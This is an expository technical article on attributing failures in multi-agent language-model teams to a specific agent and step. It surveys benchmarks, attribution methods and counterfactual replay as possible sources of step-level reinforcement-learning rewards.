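# Failure attribution as a step-level training signal for multi-agent systems

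## What problem would blame assignment solve in training a team of agents?

A multi-agent system of language models splits one task among several agents, each a language model with its own role (such as planner or coder), instructions and tools. The agents act in turn and pass messages or files to one another. Most developers build these teams by writing a different prompt for each agent and leave the models unchanged. Since about 2025, more researchers have trained the models by reinforcement learning. The team attempts a task, a checker scores the result, and the training algorithm updates the models to make the actions that led to good results more likely. But because one score covers the whole run, it doesn't show which agents helped and which did harm.

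Failure attribution began as the debugging problem of identifying, from the record of a failed run, which agent and which step caused the failure. An attributor is any model or procedure that does this automatically. If attributors work, they might provide this information for training, where the final score lacks it, and a team could learn from the individual steps in its failed runs.

For example, Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, trained a team of three agents on prediction contests in the style of Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. A data engineer cleans the raw tables and must save the training features, training labels and test features as three separate files. A modeller loads the training files, fits a model and saves it. An analyst applies that model to the test features and writes the predictions that count as the team's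 submission. All three agents share one folder.

Suppose the data engineer does everything well except save the training labels. The modeller finds no labels in the folder and reports that the file is missing. The analyst finds no model and submits nothing. The run scores zero, and someone has to decide what each agent should learn from it.

### One score for every step

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy $\pi_\theta$, a rule that gives each possible action $a_t$ a probability in the situation $s_t$. The basic update follows the gradient

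$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A_t\Big].$$

The factor $A_t$, called the advantage, is how much better the action does on average than what the policy would usually do in the same situation. A positive advantage raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it. A single run is not enough to determine the true advantage, so every algorithm has to estimate it.

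Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, makes the estimate by running the same task several times and comparing the scores. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how training divides up credit, writes it as

$$\hat{A}_i = R(\tau_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R(\tau_j),$$

where $R(\tau_i)$ is the final score of run $i$ and $G$ is the number of runs. Implementations usually also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which rescales the numbers but changes no signs.

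Suppose the data-science team attempts one contest eight times, with two runs succeeding and scoring 1 and six failing and scoring 0. The mean score is 0.25, so each successful run gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failed run gets −0.25. Every token that any agent wrote during a run gets that run's advantage. In the run with the missing labels, the data engineer's careful cleaning and the modeller's correct report get the same −0.25 as the omission that caused the failure, so the update pushes all three down equally.

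Over enough runs, much of this cancels out. Careful cleaning also occurs in winning runs, where it receives +0.75. The modeller's report is a less obvious case, because it occurs only when the labels are missing. If nothing the modeller could do at that point would save the run, every action available to it receives the same −0.25. Since the probabilities of those actions must sum to one, the expected update to each is zero. So the shared reward has no built-in bias against honest reports, but it is noisy, and only more runs can average out the noise.

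Li and colleagues note that a single run of a team can take minutes or even hours and yields one number at the end. The noise also tends to grow with the length of the run. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail score, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse than for a single-turn answer. That figure is best taken as an illustration, since Zhang says later in the same survey that no universal multiplier links variance to length.

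Training a team also breaks GRPO's assumption that all the runs in a group start from the same input. The data engineer sees the same raw tables in all eight runs, but the modeller gets three good files in one run and two in another, so its estimated advantage depends heavily on what the data engineer happened to produce. Li and colleagues therefore replaced GRPO with REINFORCE++, which normalises advantages over the whole training batch and does not assume that the runs are alike. This still does not compare one modeller with another in the same situation, so training depends more on the scores themselves.

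Then there is the case in which all eight runs fail. The mean is 0, every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, and the team learns nothing from eight full attempts. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^8$. For a team that succeeds half the time, that is 0.4% of groups. At a success rate of 10% it is 43%, and at 5% it is 66%. The tasks on which a team has most to learn are the ones that most often return no signal at all. (Eight successes also give zero everywhere, but that matters less.)

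### Step scores for a single agent

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to the result. Researchers who trained single models on mathematics faced this problem before anyone trained teams. A solution with a wrong final answer may contain thirty good lines and one bad one, and a score for the answer alone does not distinguish them. The researchers addressed this with process reward models, which score each intermediate step.

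A process reward model needs examples of good and bad steps. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method that Zhang describes, produces them without human markers. A language model finishes the problem several times from each line of a solution, and the line counts as correct if enough of the completions reach the right answer. If six of eight completions succeed from line 4 but only one of eight from line 5, line 5 probably introduced the error. Once the process reward model has learned from many such labels, it can score new solutions without extra completions.

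Zhang views process reward models as a form of credit assignment because they split one final reward among the steps that led to it. According to the survey, though, a learned score is only a prediction of how much a step mattered until someone checks it against what happens when the step changes.

Judging individual steps is easier in mathematics than in agent runs. A model can resume a half-written proof from any line, and a reader can often check a line on its own. An agent that has called a web service or overwritten a file cannot simply go back, and the quality of a search query depends on what the search returns. Zhang concludes that methods built for mathematics do not transfer directly. AgentPRM, one of the adaptations in the survey, learns the value of each step from recorded runs, because finishing every run many times would mean repeating every tool call.

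Later work of this kind covers tasks much like the data engineer's. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) develops step scores for an agent that analyses data by writing code and reading the interpreter's output, and collects cases where existing process reward models give such steps the wrong score. All of this work still concerns a single agent, whose steps all come from the same policy.

### What changes when there are several agents

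Training one agent requires assigning credit for the result to earlier steps, and training a team also requires dividing that credit among the agents. The companion survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) identifies eight units that could receive credit, ranging from the whole team through roles, agents and messages to single tokens. One is a coordinating agent's decision to bring in another agent.

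GRPO is the default in most of the team papers in that survey, which describes several problems with giving a whole team one shared reward. One agent can coast on the others' work, so an analyst that never checks its predictions gets the same +0.75 as the agents that did the hard part. Contributions are also very uneven, and a single message pointing out that a plan will not work can turn a long run from failure into success, yet it receives the same credit as routine messages. Finally, one pass-or-fail score gives very little information about each step in a long run, and the developer of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model trained to direct other agents, reports up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps in one run.

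Teams can also repair their own errors. Suppose the data engineer also forgot the labels in one of the two successful runs, but the modeller recovered them from the original table, which was still in the folder. Under a shared reward, the omission receives +0.75 like every other step in that run, and training makes forgetting slightly more likely. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey that covers failure attribution among other topics, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) stress that mistakes in a team often do not show when an agent makes them, but spread through later exchanges and surface elsewhere. A judge that evaluates each step as it happens, without seeing how the run ended, will miss some of the harm and overrate some of the mistakes.

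### Blame as a step score

An attributor reads the run after it has ended, so it can in principle follow the trail from the missing submission back to the missing file. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task its standard definition. A trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T)$ records the full run, and exactly one agent acts at each step. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if the run fails and $0$ if it succeeds. Now take a mistake that agent $i$ made at step $t$ and replace it with a correct action. Everything before step $t$ stays as it was, and everything after it changes as needed so that it is correct too. Call the edited run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is a decisive error if the edit turns failure into success:

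$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{if } Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

A run may contain several such errors. The definition then picks the earliest:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\,:\,\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1} t.$$

In the example, this is the step where the data engineer saved its files without the labels. If the labels had been in the folder and the other two agents had done their jobs properly, the team would have submitted its predictions. The modeller's report does not qualify because it was not a mistake.

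Read strictly, the provision about later steps makes the first mistake of any kind decisive, because the edit also corrects every later mistake. A clumsy but harmless piece of cleaning would then be blamed for the missing file. The experts who labelled failed runs for Zhang and colleagues worked less strictly, looking for the most severe mistake when several agents had erred. That is closer to what most people mean by blame, but it requires judgement that the formula leaves out.

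Qi and colleagues define the attributor as a function that takes the system's configuration, the user's request and the trajectory. It returns a pair $(i, t)$ if the run failed and nothing if it succeeded. They also say that the field has not settled what attribution should find. Some studies look for an agent and a step, others look for a type of error or a fault in the workflow, and many do not distinguish where a failure appears from the event that caused it.

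The proposal is to use the attributor's verdict as the step score. In its simplest form, a failed run gives

$$c_t = -1 \text{ if } t = t^*, \quad \text{and } c_t = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

A designer can train on $c_t$ alone or add a weighted $c_t$ to the shared reward. The signals for the run with the missing labels compare as follows.

| Step | Agent | Action | Shared reward, 2 of 8 runs succeed | Shared reward, all 8 fail | Verdict as score |
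|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data engineer | Inspects the tables | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Data engineer | Fills gaps, scales numbers | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Data engineer | Saves features, omits labels | −0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Modeller | Reports the missing labels | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Analyst | Finds no model, submits nothing | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The proposal has the most to offer in the fifth column. When every run fails, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, while an attributor can still return eight verdicts. But a verdict can only penalize. It lowers the probability of leaving out the labels but doesn't show what the data engineer should have done, and it gives no credit to a modeller who rescues a run. The verdict also has to be right, and the best method that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025 identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the responsible step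 in 14.2%. Even a correct verdict may not match the advantage, which depends on what the real team would have done next, not on an ideal continuation.

Some training methods already come close. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, turn blame into a number for each role. They read the execution record, find which of the role's own components were the root cause of a failure, and charge the role

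$$c^{\rho} = -\frac{|F^{\rho}|}{|V^{\rho}|},$$

where $V^{\rho}$ is the set of components the role is responsible for and $F^{\rho}$ is the part of that set at fault. If each step of the example counts as one component, the data engineer pays −1/3 and the other two agents pay nothing. The charge falls on the role as a whole, so the two good cleaning steps share in it. Guo and colleagues do not rely on blame alone. It enters as one of five weighted terms, next to whether the role's output is readable, whether its contribution is valid, whether the workflow runs to the end and whether the answer is correct.

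Li and colleagues use a stronger language model, which they call a coach, to score every action from 0 to 10 based on the agent's role, its input, what it did and what its tools returned. If a file is missing, they say the coach should mark down the agent that failed to produce it and spare the one that correctly reported the problem. They instruct the coach to trace a missing file to the agent that should have saved it, but the scoring scale in the same instructions assigns 2 or 3 points to code that crashed because of an upstream failure, so an agent can still score badly for another agent's omission.

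The coach also criticises everything that could be better, whether or not it affected the result. Li and colleagues see this as a weakness, and one of their ideas for future work is close to failure attribution. A judge would work backwards from the outcome, asking at each agent whether its actions explain what happened. If they do, the credit or blame stops there. If not, the judge passes the remaining credit or blame to the previous agent. In the example, the judge would trace the lack of a submission from the analyst to the missing model, then to the missing labels, and so to the data engineer. Unlike a bare verdict, this scheme would also reward an agent whose action saved the team.

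Few methods assign credit within a team of agents. Zhang's survey of credit assignment, which covers work up to 31 July 2026, lists 56 core methods for language models, and only four are for multi-agent systems. These are Li and colleagues' coach; M-GRPO, which compares results across different line-ups of the team; SHARP, which estimates what each agent adds to various subsets of the other agents; and Dr. MAS, which normalises advantages separately for each agent. None of the four trains on a verdict that names one agent and one step. The companion survey of agent teams, which covers work up to 4 May 2026, is broader, with 84 entries that include benchmarks and older work. It classifies 23 as assigning credit to individual agents, but nine of those still use a shared reward. Two entries assign credit to single messages, and only one, C3, estimates what would have happened had the message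 been different. Zhang selected both collections by hand and does not claim that either is complete, so the exact proportions mean little.

Qi and colleagues compare 29 attribution methods, nearly all built to explain failures to developers or to guide a repair while the system runs. They judge that the process of finding a fault, confirming its cause and feeding back a repair remains incomplete, partly because most studies test whether a method locates the fault correctly, not whether acting on its answer improves anything.

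## How well can a language model find the guilty step by reading the log?

The simplest attributor is a language model that reads the log of a failed run and names the step at fault, without rerunning anything. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested such attributors in 2025, in the study that defined the decisive error. They gathered 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, asked experts to label the responsible agent and step in each, and released the set as the Who&When benchmark. CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a new team for each task, accounts for 126 of the runs, which average about nine steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a fixed team designed by hand, and are several times longer.

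The study compared three procedures. In the first, the model reads the whole log and identifies the decisive error in a single answer. In the second, it reads the log one step at a time and judges after each step whether the decisive error has occurred, and the first yes is its answer. The third is a binary search, in which the model picks the half of the log that it judges to contain the error, discards the other half and repeats until one step remains. For a log of 64 steps, going step by step can take up to 64 questions, while the binary search takes six. But the binary search can't recover from a wrong choice, so a model that picks the correct half 90% of the time gets all six choices right in only $0.9^6 \approx 53\%$ of runs.

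In the run with the missing labels, a model reading the log one step at a time would have to detect at step 3 that one of the three required files was missing. A model given the whole log can also work backwards from the modeller's complaint at step 4.

The best 2025 scores were 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the guilty step. Models identified the agent most accurately when they read the whole log at once, and the step most accurately when they went through the log step by step. The agent is easier to identify because a team has few agents, and a model that picks the wrong step can still name the right agent.

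### Scores in late 2026

Those numbers are out of date. In the closest repeat, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted five recent commercial models on 63 of the short Who&When runs and 28 of the long ones. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 66.7% of the short runs and the right step in 50.8%. On the long runs, it named the right agent in 82.1% and the right step in 35.7%. The best step scores among the five models were 52.4% on short runs and 39.3% on long ones. With 28 runs, one answer changes the score by 3.6 points, so the ranking of the models means little, but the rise since 2025 is far too large to be noise.

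In the long runs, seven small open models found the faulty step at most 10.7% of the time, and the commercial models at least 25%. These figures suggest that larger models are better at this task, although Zheng and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably better. Zheng and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the faulty step from the internal activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. Whichever prompting procedure was used, the model's answers identified the step in at most 14.3% of short runs, while the probe identified it in 47.6%. The activations therefore seem to contain more information about the failure than the answers do. However, the probe was trained on Who&When labels and may partly have learned where in a run such labels tend to fall.

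A better procedure also helps. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) presents an attributor that audits how each agent used the information it received. In one example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces that lie farthest apart. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair goes into the final answer. Tracing the answer back to its source leads to the program, even though the mistake happened when the next agent read the program's output.

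BLADE first identifies the earlier steps that each step depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs. It then selects at most two likely sources for each step and classifies how the step used them. The nine possible labels include faithful use, misinterpretation, adopting a claim without checking it, passing on an existing error and repairing one. Finally, the model rereads the whole log with these findings attached and picks the decisive step. It can pick any step, even one with no finding against it.

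All three stages run on Jev, a model that returns probabilities over fixed options instead of writing text. Averaged over five sets of failed runs (1,228 runs in total), BLADE found the guilty step in 57.6% of cases and the guilty agent in 66.8%. Jev found the step in 52.0% of cases when it read the whole log without the audit. Neither method had access to the correct answer to the task. Giving Jev only the dependencies between steps had mixed results. Adding the audit findings to those dependencies raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points on each of the four sets where Guo, Long and Zhang tried it.

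The 14.2% and 57.6% figures are not directly comparable, because the model and most of the runs are different. Three of the five sets come from a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, whose 12,326 failures are artificial. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) made them by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. They kept only the runs in which the injection turned success into failure (*ReCast*, 2026). The average weights each set equally, so injected failures make up three fifths of it.

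| Runs | Failures | Whole log, step (%) | BLADE, step (%) | BLADE, agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, CaptainAgent | Natural | 50.0 | 54.0 | 66.7 |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | Natural | 24.1 | 31.0 | 58.6 |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Injected | 78.7 | 80.9 | 84.0 |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Injected | 52.6 | 56.6 | 59.2 |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Injected | 54.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Average of the five | | 52.0 | 57.6 | 66.8 |

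Whole-log prompting finds 78.7% of the injected errors in Magentic-One runs but only 24.1% of the natural ones. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with other models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, identified the guilty step in 70.4% of the Who&When Pro runs they used, but in 22.2% of the short Who&When runs and 10.3% of the long ones.

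One possible reason is that an injected error can look out of place. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a classifier that scores each step separately by the words in its reasoning. In two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, it picked the faulty step in 95.2% and 100% of runs. BLADE's evaluation used neither system, and Guo, Long and Zhang removed log fields that would have revealed the injection point. But Xu and Gao saw a similar effect on another benchmark, AFTraj, which contains both injected and natural failures. A word classifier was right on 65.7% of the injected errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1% and 54.5%. Attributors trained on injected errors could also learn to rely on wording that looks out of place. *AgenTracer* (2026), for example, was trained on replayed and injected failures.

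The natural failures are the better guide to how accurately an attributor would work in training, because a team in training makes its own mistakes. Across all 184 natural failures, BLADE's step accuracy works out to about 47%, compared with 42% for whole-log prompting.

### Long runs and missing inputs

Accuracy falls as runs get longer. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) labelled 486 failed runs from customer service for an airline and a shop, where runs average 29 steps, and from software engineering, where they average 120. Seven large models, each reading the whole log, found the decisive step in 41.5% to 52.5% of the customer-service runs and 7.0% to 17.4% of the software runs. Those tasks differ in more than length, so BLADE's results give a cleaner comparison, within one team and one kind of failure. On the injected Magentic-One failures, its step accuracy was 78.8% for runs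 with four to seven agent steps and 56.1% for longer ones.

A long log is hard to fit into a prompt, and it also contains more mistakes that could plausibly be the decisive one. Three annotators working for Qi, Yin and colleagues found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, an average of 7.6 per run, and only one per run was decisive. Agents later repaired 62% of the other errors, 31% persisted to the end of the run, and no later step relied on the remaining 7%.

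One of the airline runs shows how this misleads a reader. A customer wants to change a booking and, if possible, upgrade it for at most $200. At step 13 the agent forgets a $30 insurance fee. At step 25 it offers to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline requires the same cabin class for the whole booking. The payment fails, and after trying other ways to pay, the agent transfers the customer to a human. A reader would blame the payments if looking for the visible failure, or the fee if looking for the first mistake with lasting effects. The annotators chose step 25, because the plan was impossible however the customer paid.

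TrajDebug, the attributor in that study, follows each error through the rest of the run, keeping nearby steps in detail and summarising distant ones. It records an error only if it can quote both the wrong claim and the text that the claim contradicts. It then checks whether a later step repaired the error and whether the error still shows in the outcome, and it chooses the guilty step from the errors that still show. Over seven datasets, it identified the guilty step 34.1% of the time on average, compared with 25.7% for the same model prompted directly. On the 120-step software runs, TrajDebug was right 24.4% of the time and direct prompting 17.4%.

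The log may also omit information the attributor needs. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that the missing input makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the benchmark's runs. They collected 220 new failures with the prompts, the context visible to each agent, the tool results and the system's configuration.

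With all of this available, an attributor that could look up parts of the record as needed found the agent in 65.9% of runs and the step in 30.3%. When Chen and colleagues hid the inputs and the configuration, its accuracy dropped to 54% for the agent and 17% for the step. The full record added about 12 percentage points for the agent and 13 for the step, which they report as relative improvements of 22% and 76%. Hiding the inputs alone lowered step accuracy almost as much as hiding both. These attributors were also given the correct answer to the task or the result of its tests. Without that information, accuracy with full records was 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step.

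Missing inputs are avoidable in training, because whoever trains the team also runs it and can save every prompt. Early mistakes look harder to deal with. In the Magentic-One runs, the attributor found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan often causes no visible problems until much later.

### Is there only one right answer?

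Step accuracy counts a verdict as correct only if it matches the label, which presumes that a failed run has one guilty step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Tanjim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that does not make this assumption. It contains 289 failed runs of CaptainAgent and Magentic-One teams. Three experts independently read each run and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. For each marked step, they gave a reason and the action the agent should have taken instead.

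Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Disagreement between two experts reached about 60%. According to In and colleagues, this is because a team can often solve a task in several valid ways, and what counts as a mistake depends on which way the reader has in mind. In their example, one analyst expects the team to search the web first, while another finds it acceptable to start by writing code, so the two reasonably blame different steps.

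The benchmark accordingly scores a ranking of steps. A model reads each run three times, and the steps it blames most often go to the top. A good ranking puts the steps with the most expert votes first, which the score measures by

$$\mathrm{DCG@5} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

where $g_i$ is larger the more experts marked the step in position $i$. Dividing by the best possible value gives a number between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the short runs and 0.44 on the long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. From such results In and colleagues conclude that language models are capable of failure attribution and that the low scores in earlier work came from assuming a single answer.

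That conclusion seems too strong. A ranking score of 0.79 includes credit for partly right answers, so it does not mean that 79% of verdicts are correct. The experts in this benchmark also answered a different question from the one in Who&When. If two of them consider step 3 decisive but only one also marks step 7, they count as disagreeing.

People agree more when they have to choose one step. Before discussing their answers, the annotators in Chen and colleagues' study scored 0.64 for agreement on the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators in Qi, Yin and colleagues' study scored 0.91 on customer service runs and 0.67 on software runs. Both of these figures may overstate agreement, because the annotators had seen suggestions from three language models. The software figure also excludes 24 of the original 110 runs, in which no two of the three annotators had picked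 the same step. The 56.1% therefore overstates the ambiguity, though some ambiguity is real, especially in long technical runs.

The decisive-error definition can accommodate some of this disagreement. It selects the earliest decisive error, so having several plausible candidate steps is not in itself an objection to the definition. But it presupposes agreement on which actions were mistakes, and the web-first and code-first analysts disagree about that.

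Benchmarks also define the guilty step differently. Chen and colleagues blame the step at which failure became inevitable. If an agent invents a fact and a verifier whose job is to catch such errors lets it through, they blame the verifier. If the missing labels in the data-science example were still in the original table, and the modeller's role included recovering lost files, they would blame the modeller for reporting the omission without fixing it. Under the Who&When definition, the data engineer would be at fault for omitting the labels. An attributor could therefore analyse the run perfectly and still score zero on it under one of these definitions.

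Exact-match accuracy therefore measures how often an attributor matches one group of annotators' labels under one definition. Xu and Gao note that a different but valid verdict counts as wrong, and according to *DeFA* (2026) even some Who&When Pro runs have more than one acceptable answer. If a fifth of the runs had two equally good answers and the label recorded one at random, a perfect attributor would score 90%. Ambiguity alone would explain BLADE's 31% on the natural Magentic-One failures only if the typical run had about three equally good answers, so most of those misses are probably real mistakes.

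Some wrong verdicts will be near misses, but exact matching treats a verdict that is one step off the same as one that is forty steps off. A match also doesn't show that the attributor understood the failure. On the video tasks in Who&When Pro, Xu and Gao found that always blaming the last step was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4.1.

Partial credit has its own problem, because it can reward blaming everyone. Xu and Gao also examined Aegis, a benchmark that asks for the set of faulty agents and scores each name separately. Blaming every agent in every run earned 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When they required the exact set, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and blaming everyone scored 1.5%. The difference matters for training because blaming every agent gives the same signal as the shared penalty.

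The labels for natural failures are also limited because they too come from people reading logs. The annotators judged that a correct action at the chosen step would have made the run succeed, but nobody tested this by correcting the step and running the team again.

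## Can blame be checked by re-running the team?

Counterfactual replay can run that test. A program restores the team to its state just before step $t$, with the same files in the folder and the same messages in each agent's context. It then replaces the recorded action, lets the team continue without further help, and scores the new result. In the example, the program would restore the folder to its state before step 3, save all three files and hand over to the modeller. If the team then submits valid predictions, correcting that one step was enough to fix the run.

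Reading the log can't establish which step caused a failure, because many mistakes do no harm. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted two coding agents from points within 107 failed attempts to fix real software bugs and estimated the chance of success from each point. They also asked four language models to mark where the runs went wrong. Models from different families agreed on the exact step in only 21 of 57 cases, and the newest models found mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 successful runs.

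Replay also differs from the decisive-error definition, which corrects every later step as well. In a replay, the later agents are as likely to make mistakes as before, so a harmless early mistake is no longer blamed for everything that followed it. But the result then depends on what those agents do in the replay. If the analyst happens to crash, the missing labels will appear not to have mattered.

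Some failed runs have no single step that made success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failed runs of customer-service agents. They replayed each agent's changes to the database and looked for the first change after which the known correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 runs (11.1%) contained such a change. In most of the others, the agent stopped while the goal was still achievable, often by handing the customer to a human. The missing-labels run is similar because the original tables are still in the folder. A replay could succeed by saving the labels at step 3 or by recovering them at step 4, so a rule such as "take the earliest" is needed to choose between the two steps.

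### Why one replay proves little

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a team that failed once may succeed on a second try with nothing corrected. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how often this happens. Their agents handle refunds, recalls and stock losses for a simulated online shop, and the researchers kept 62 failures from tasks that the agent had failed repeatedly. When they replayed the agent's original action at a randomly chosen step and let the agent continue from there, it still succeeded 27.7% of the time.

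They therefore subtract a placebo from every result:

$$\text{effect of the correction} = \frac{n_{\text{corrected}} - n_{\text{original}}}{k}.$$

Here $n_{\text{corrected}}$ is the number of continuations, out of $k$, that succeed after the corrected action, and $n_{\text{original}}$ is the same count after the agent's original action. Canale and Soulis used $k = 5$. In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. For most of the models that proposed a corrected email, all five continuations succeeded with the correction, compared with one of five with the original. Another model blamed the refund at step 42. None of the five continuations succeeded with its correction, but three of five succeeded with the original refund, so a single replay from step 42 would probably have succeeded without any correction and looked like a repair.

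Canale and Soulis also delete free-text explanations from the replacement action to stop the corrector from passing hints. The action can then help the agent only by changing the state of the shop or by revealing a record the agent had skipped. Without such a rule, a correction at a harmless step could contain the solution to the whole task.

Re-running a team from a saved state also requires restoring that state correctly. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools fail at random, then continued from each with a fixed program in place of a language model. The restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number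 generator, and restoring it removed every difference. Five copies of the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have exposed the fault. None of the differences changed the final grade, and it is unknown how much such errors affect real agents.

Replaying each step several times takes a lot of computation. Testing every step of a 40-step run with eight continuations each takes 320 continuations. A continuation from step 1 runs all 40 steps and one from step 40 runs only the last, so the average is 20.5 steps and the total is 6,560, equivalent to 164 complete runs. Placebos double this work. If six of the eight runs in a GRPO group fail, checking them all takes the equivalent of 984 complete runs, even without placebos. Eight continuations per step also give imprecise estimates. At a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points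 for one rate and 25 for the difference between two.

An attributor that reads the log can reduce the number of continuations needed by first picking out suspect steps. Testing three suspect steps, with eight corrected and eight placebo continuations for each, takes 48 continuations. A binary search for the first irrecoverable step would take a similar number.

### Resampling the step

Corrections usually come from a stronger model that may know the answer. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the same model instead. It keeps all steps before step $k$, resamples the action at step $k$, and runs forward from there many times. The effect of step $k$ is the change in the share of bad outcomes compared with the recorded run.

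Resampling one step also reruns every later step, which can make a harmless step look responsible for the failure. Suppose the data engineer omits the labels at step 3 in half of all attempts, and the team always succeeds when the labels are there. Resampling step 1, which only looks at the tables, fixes half of the failed runs because step 3 runs again too. Shah's point-of-commitment rule addresses this by assigning blame to the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero. In the middle column of the table below, the rule correctly identifies step 3.

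| Step resampled | Runs rescued if the modeller never recovers lost labels | Runs rescued if it does so 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data engineer inspects the tables | 50% | 55% |
| 2. Data engineer cleans the data | 50% | 55% |
| 3. Data engineer saves the files | 50% | 55% |
| 4. Modeller reports the missing labels | 0% | 10% |
| 5. Analyst submits nothing | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows a weakness of the rule. The step it blames can depend on how many continuations the developer runs. If the modeller occasionally rebuilds the labels from the original table, step 4 has a small effect of its own. With few continuations, that effect can't be distinguished from noise and the rule blames step 3. With enough of them, the effect becomes statistically clear and the rule instead blames step 4, the modeller's honest report. The method also fails on consistent mistakes. If the data engineer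 always omits the labels, resampling never makes the run succeed, so the method finds no cause.

Some failures need two mistakes together, and testing steps one at a time then counts the damage twice. Shah built an artificial case in which the run fails only if both of two steps go wrong, with numbers that imply a 30% chance of each going wrong when resampled. Resampling either step alone cuts the failure rate from 100% to 30%, an effect of 0.70 each, or 1.40 in total. But resampling both cuts it only to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, a true total of 0.91. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each step's effect over both situations, with the other step kept and with it resampled:

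$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.3) + (0.3 - 0.09)\big] = 0.455.$$

Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for two of the steps, and about zero for a third that played no part. These checks used artificial models with known causes, and the method doesn't cover tools with real side effects, so its accuracy on real teams is still unknown.

### Giving both runs the same luck

Much of the noise in a replay comes from what happens after the changed step. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) remove part of this noise with TWICE, a method they built to train single agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents.

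A language model can pick its next word by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the random numbers are Gumbel noise, this is exactly equivalent to ordinary sampling. TWICE ties each set of random numbers to a turn, a line and a position within the line. To test a search query, it draws an alternative query with fresh numbers, then reuses the original run's numbers for the later turns. Because the numbers are tied to turns and lines, they match again between the two runs even when one query is longer than the other.

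Let $U$ be the score of the original run and $U'$ that of its twin. On average the difference $U - U'$ equals the advantage of the original action, whether or not the runs share their luck. What changes is the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(U - U') = (1-\rho)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\text{independent}},$$

where $\rho$ measures how closely the twins' results move together. Suppose a query makes no difference and the agent succeeds half the time from there. Two independent continuations will disagree in half of all cases, and the query gets a credit of +1 or −1 that it did nothing to earn. Twins mostly tie, which is the right answer. Surio and colleagues measured $\rho = 0.57$, so the variance fell to 43%, and one twin was worth about 2.3 independent replays.

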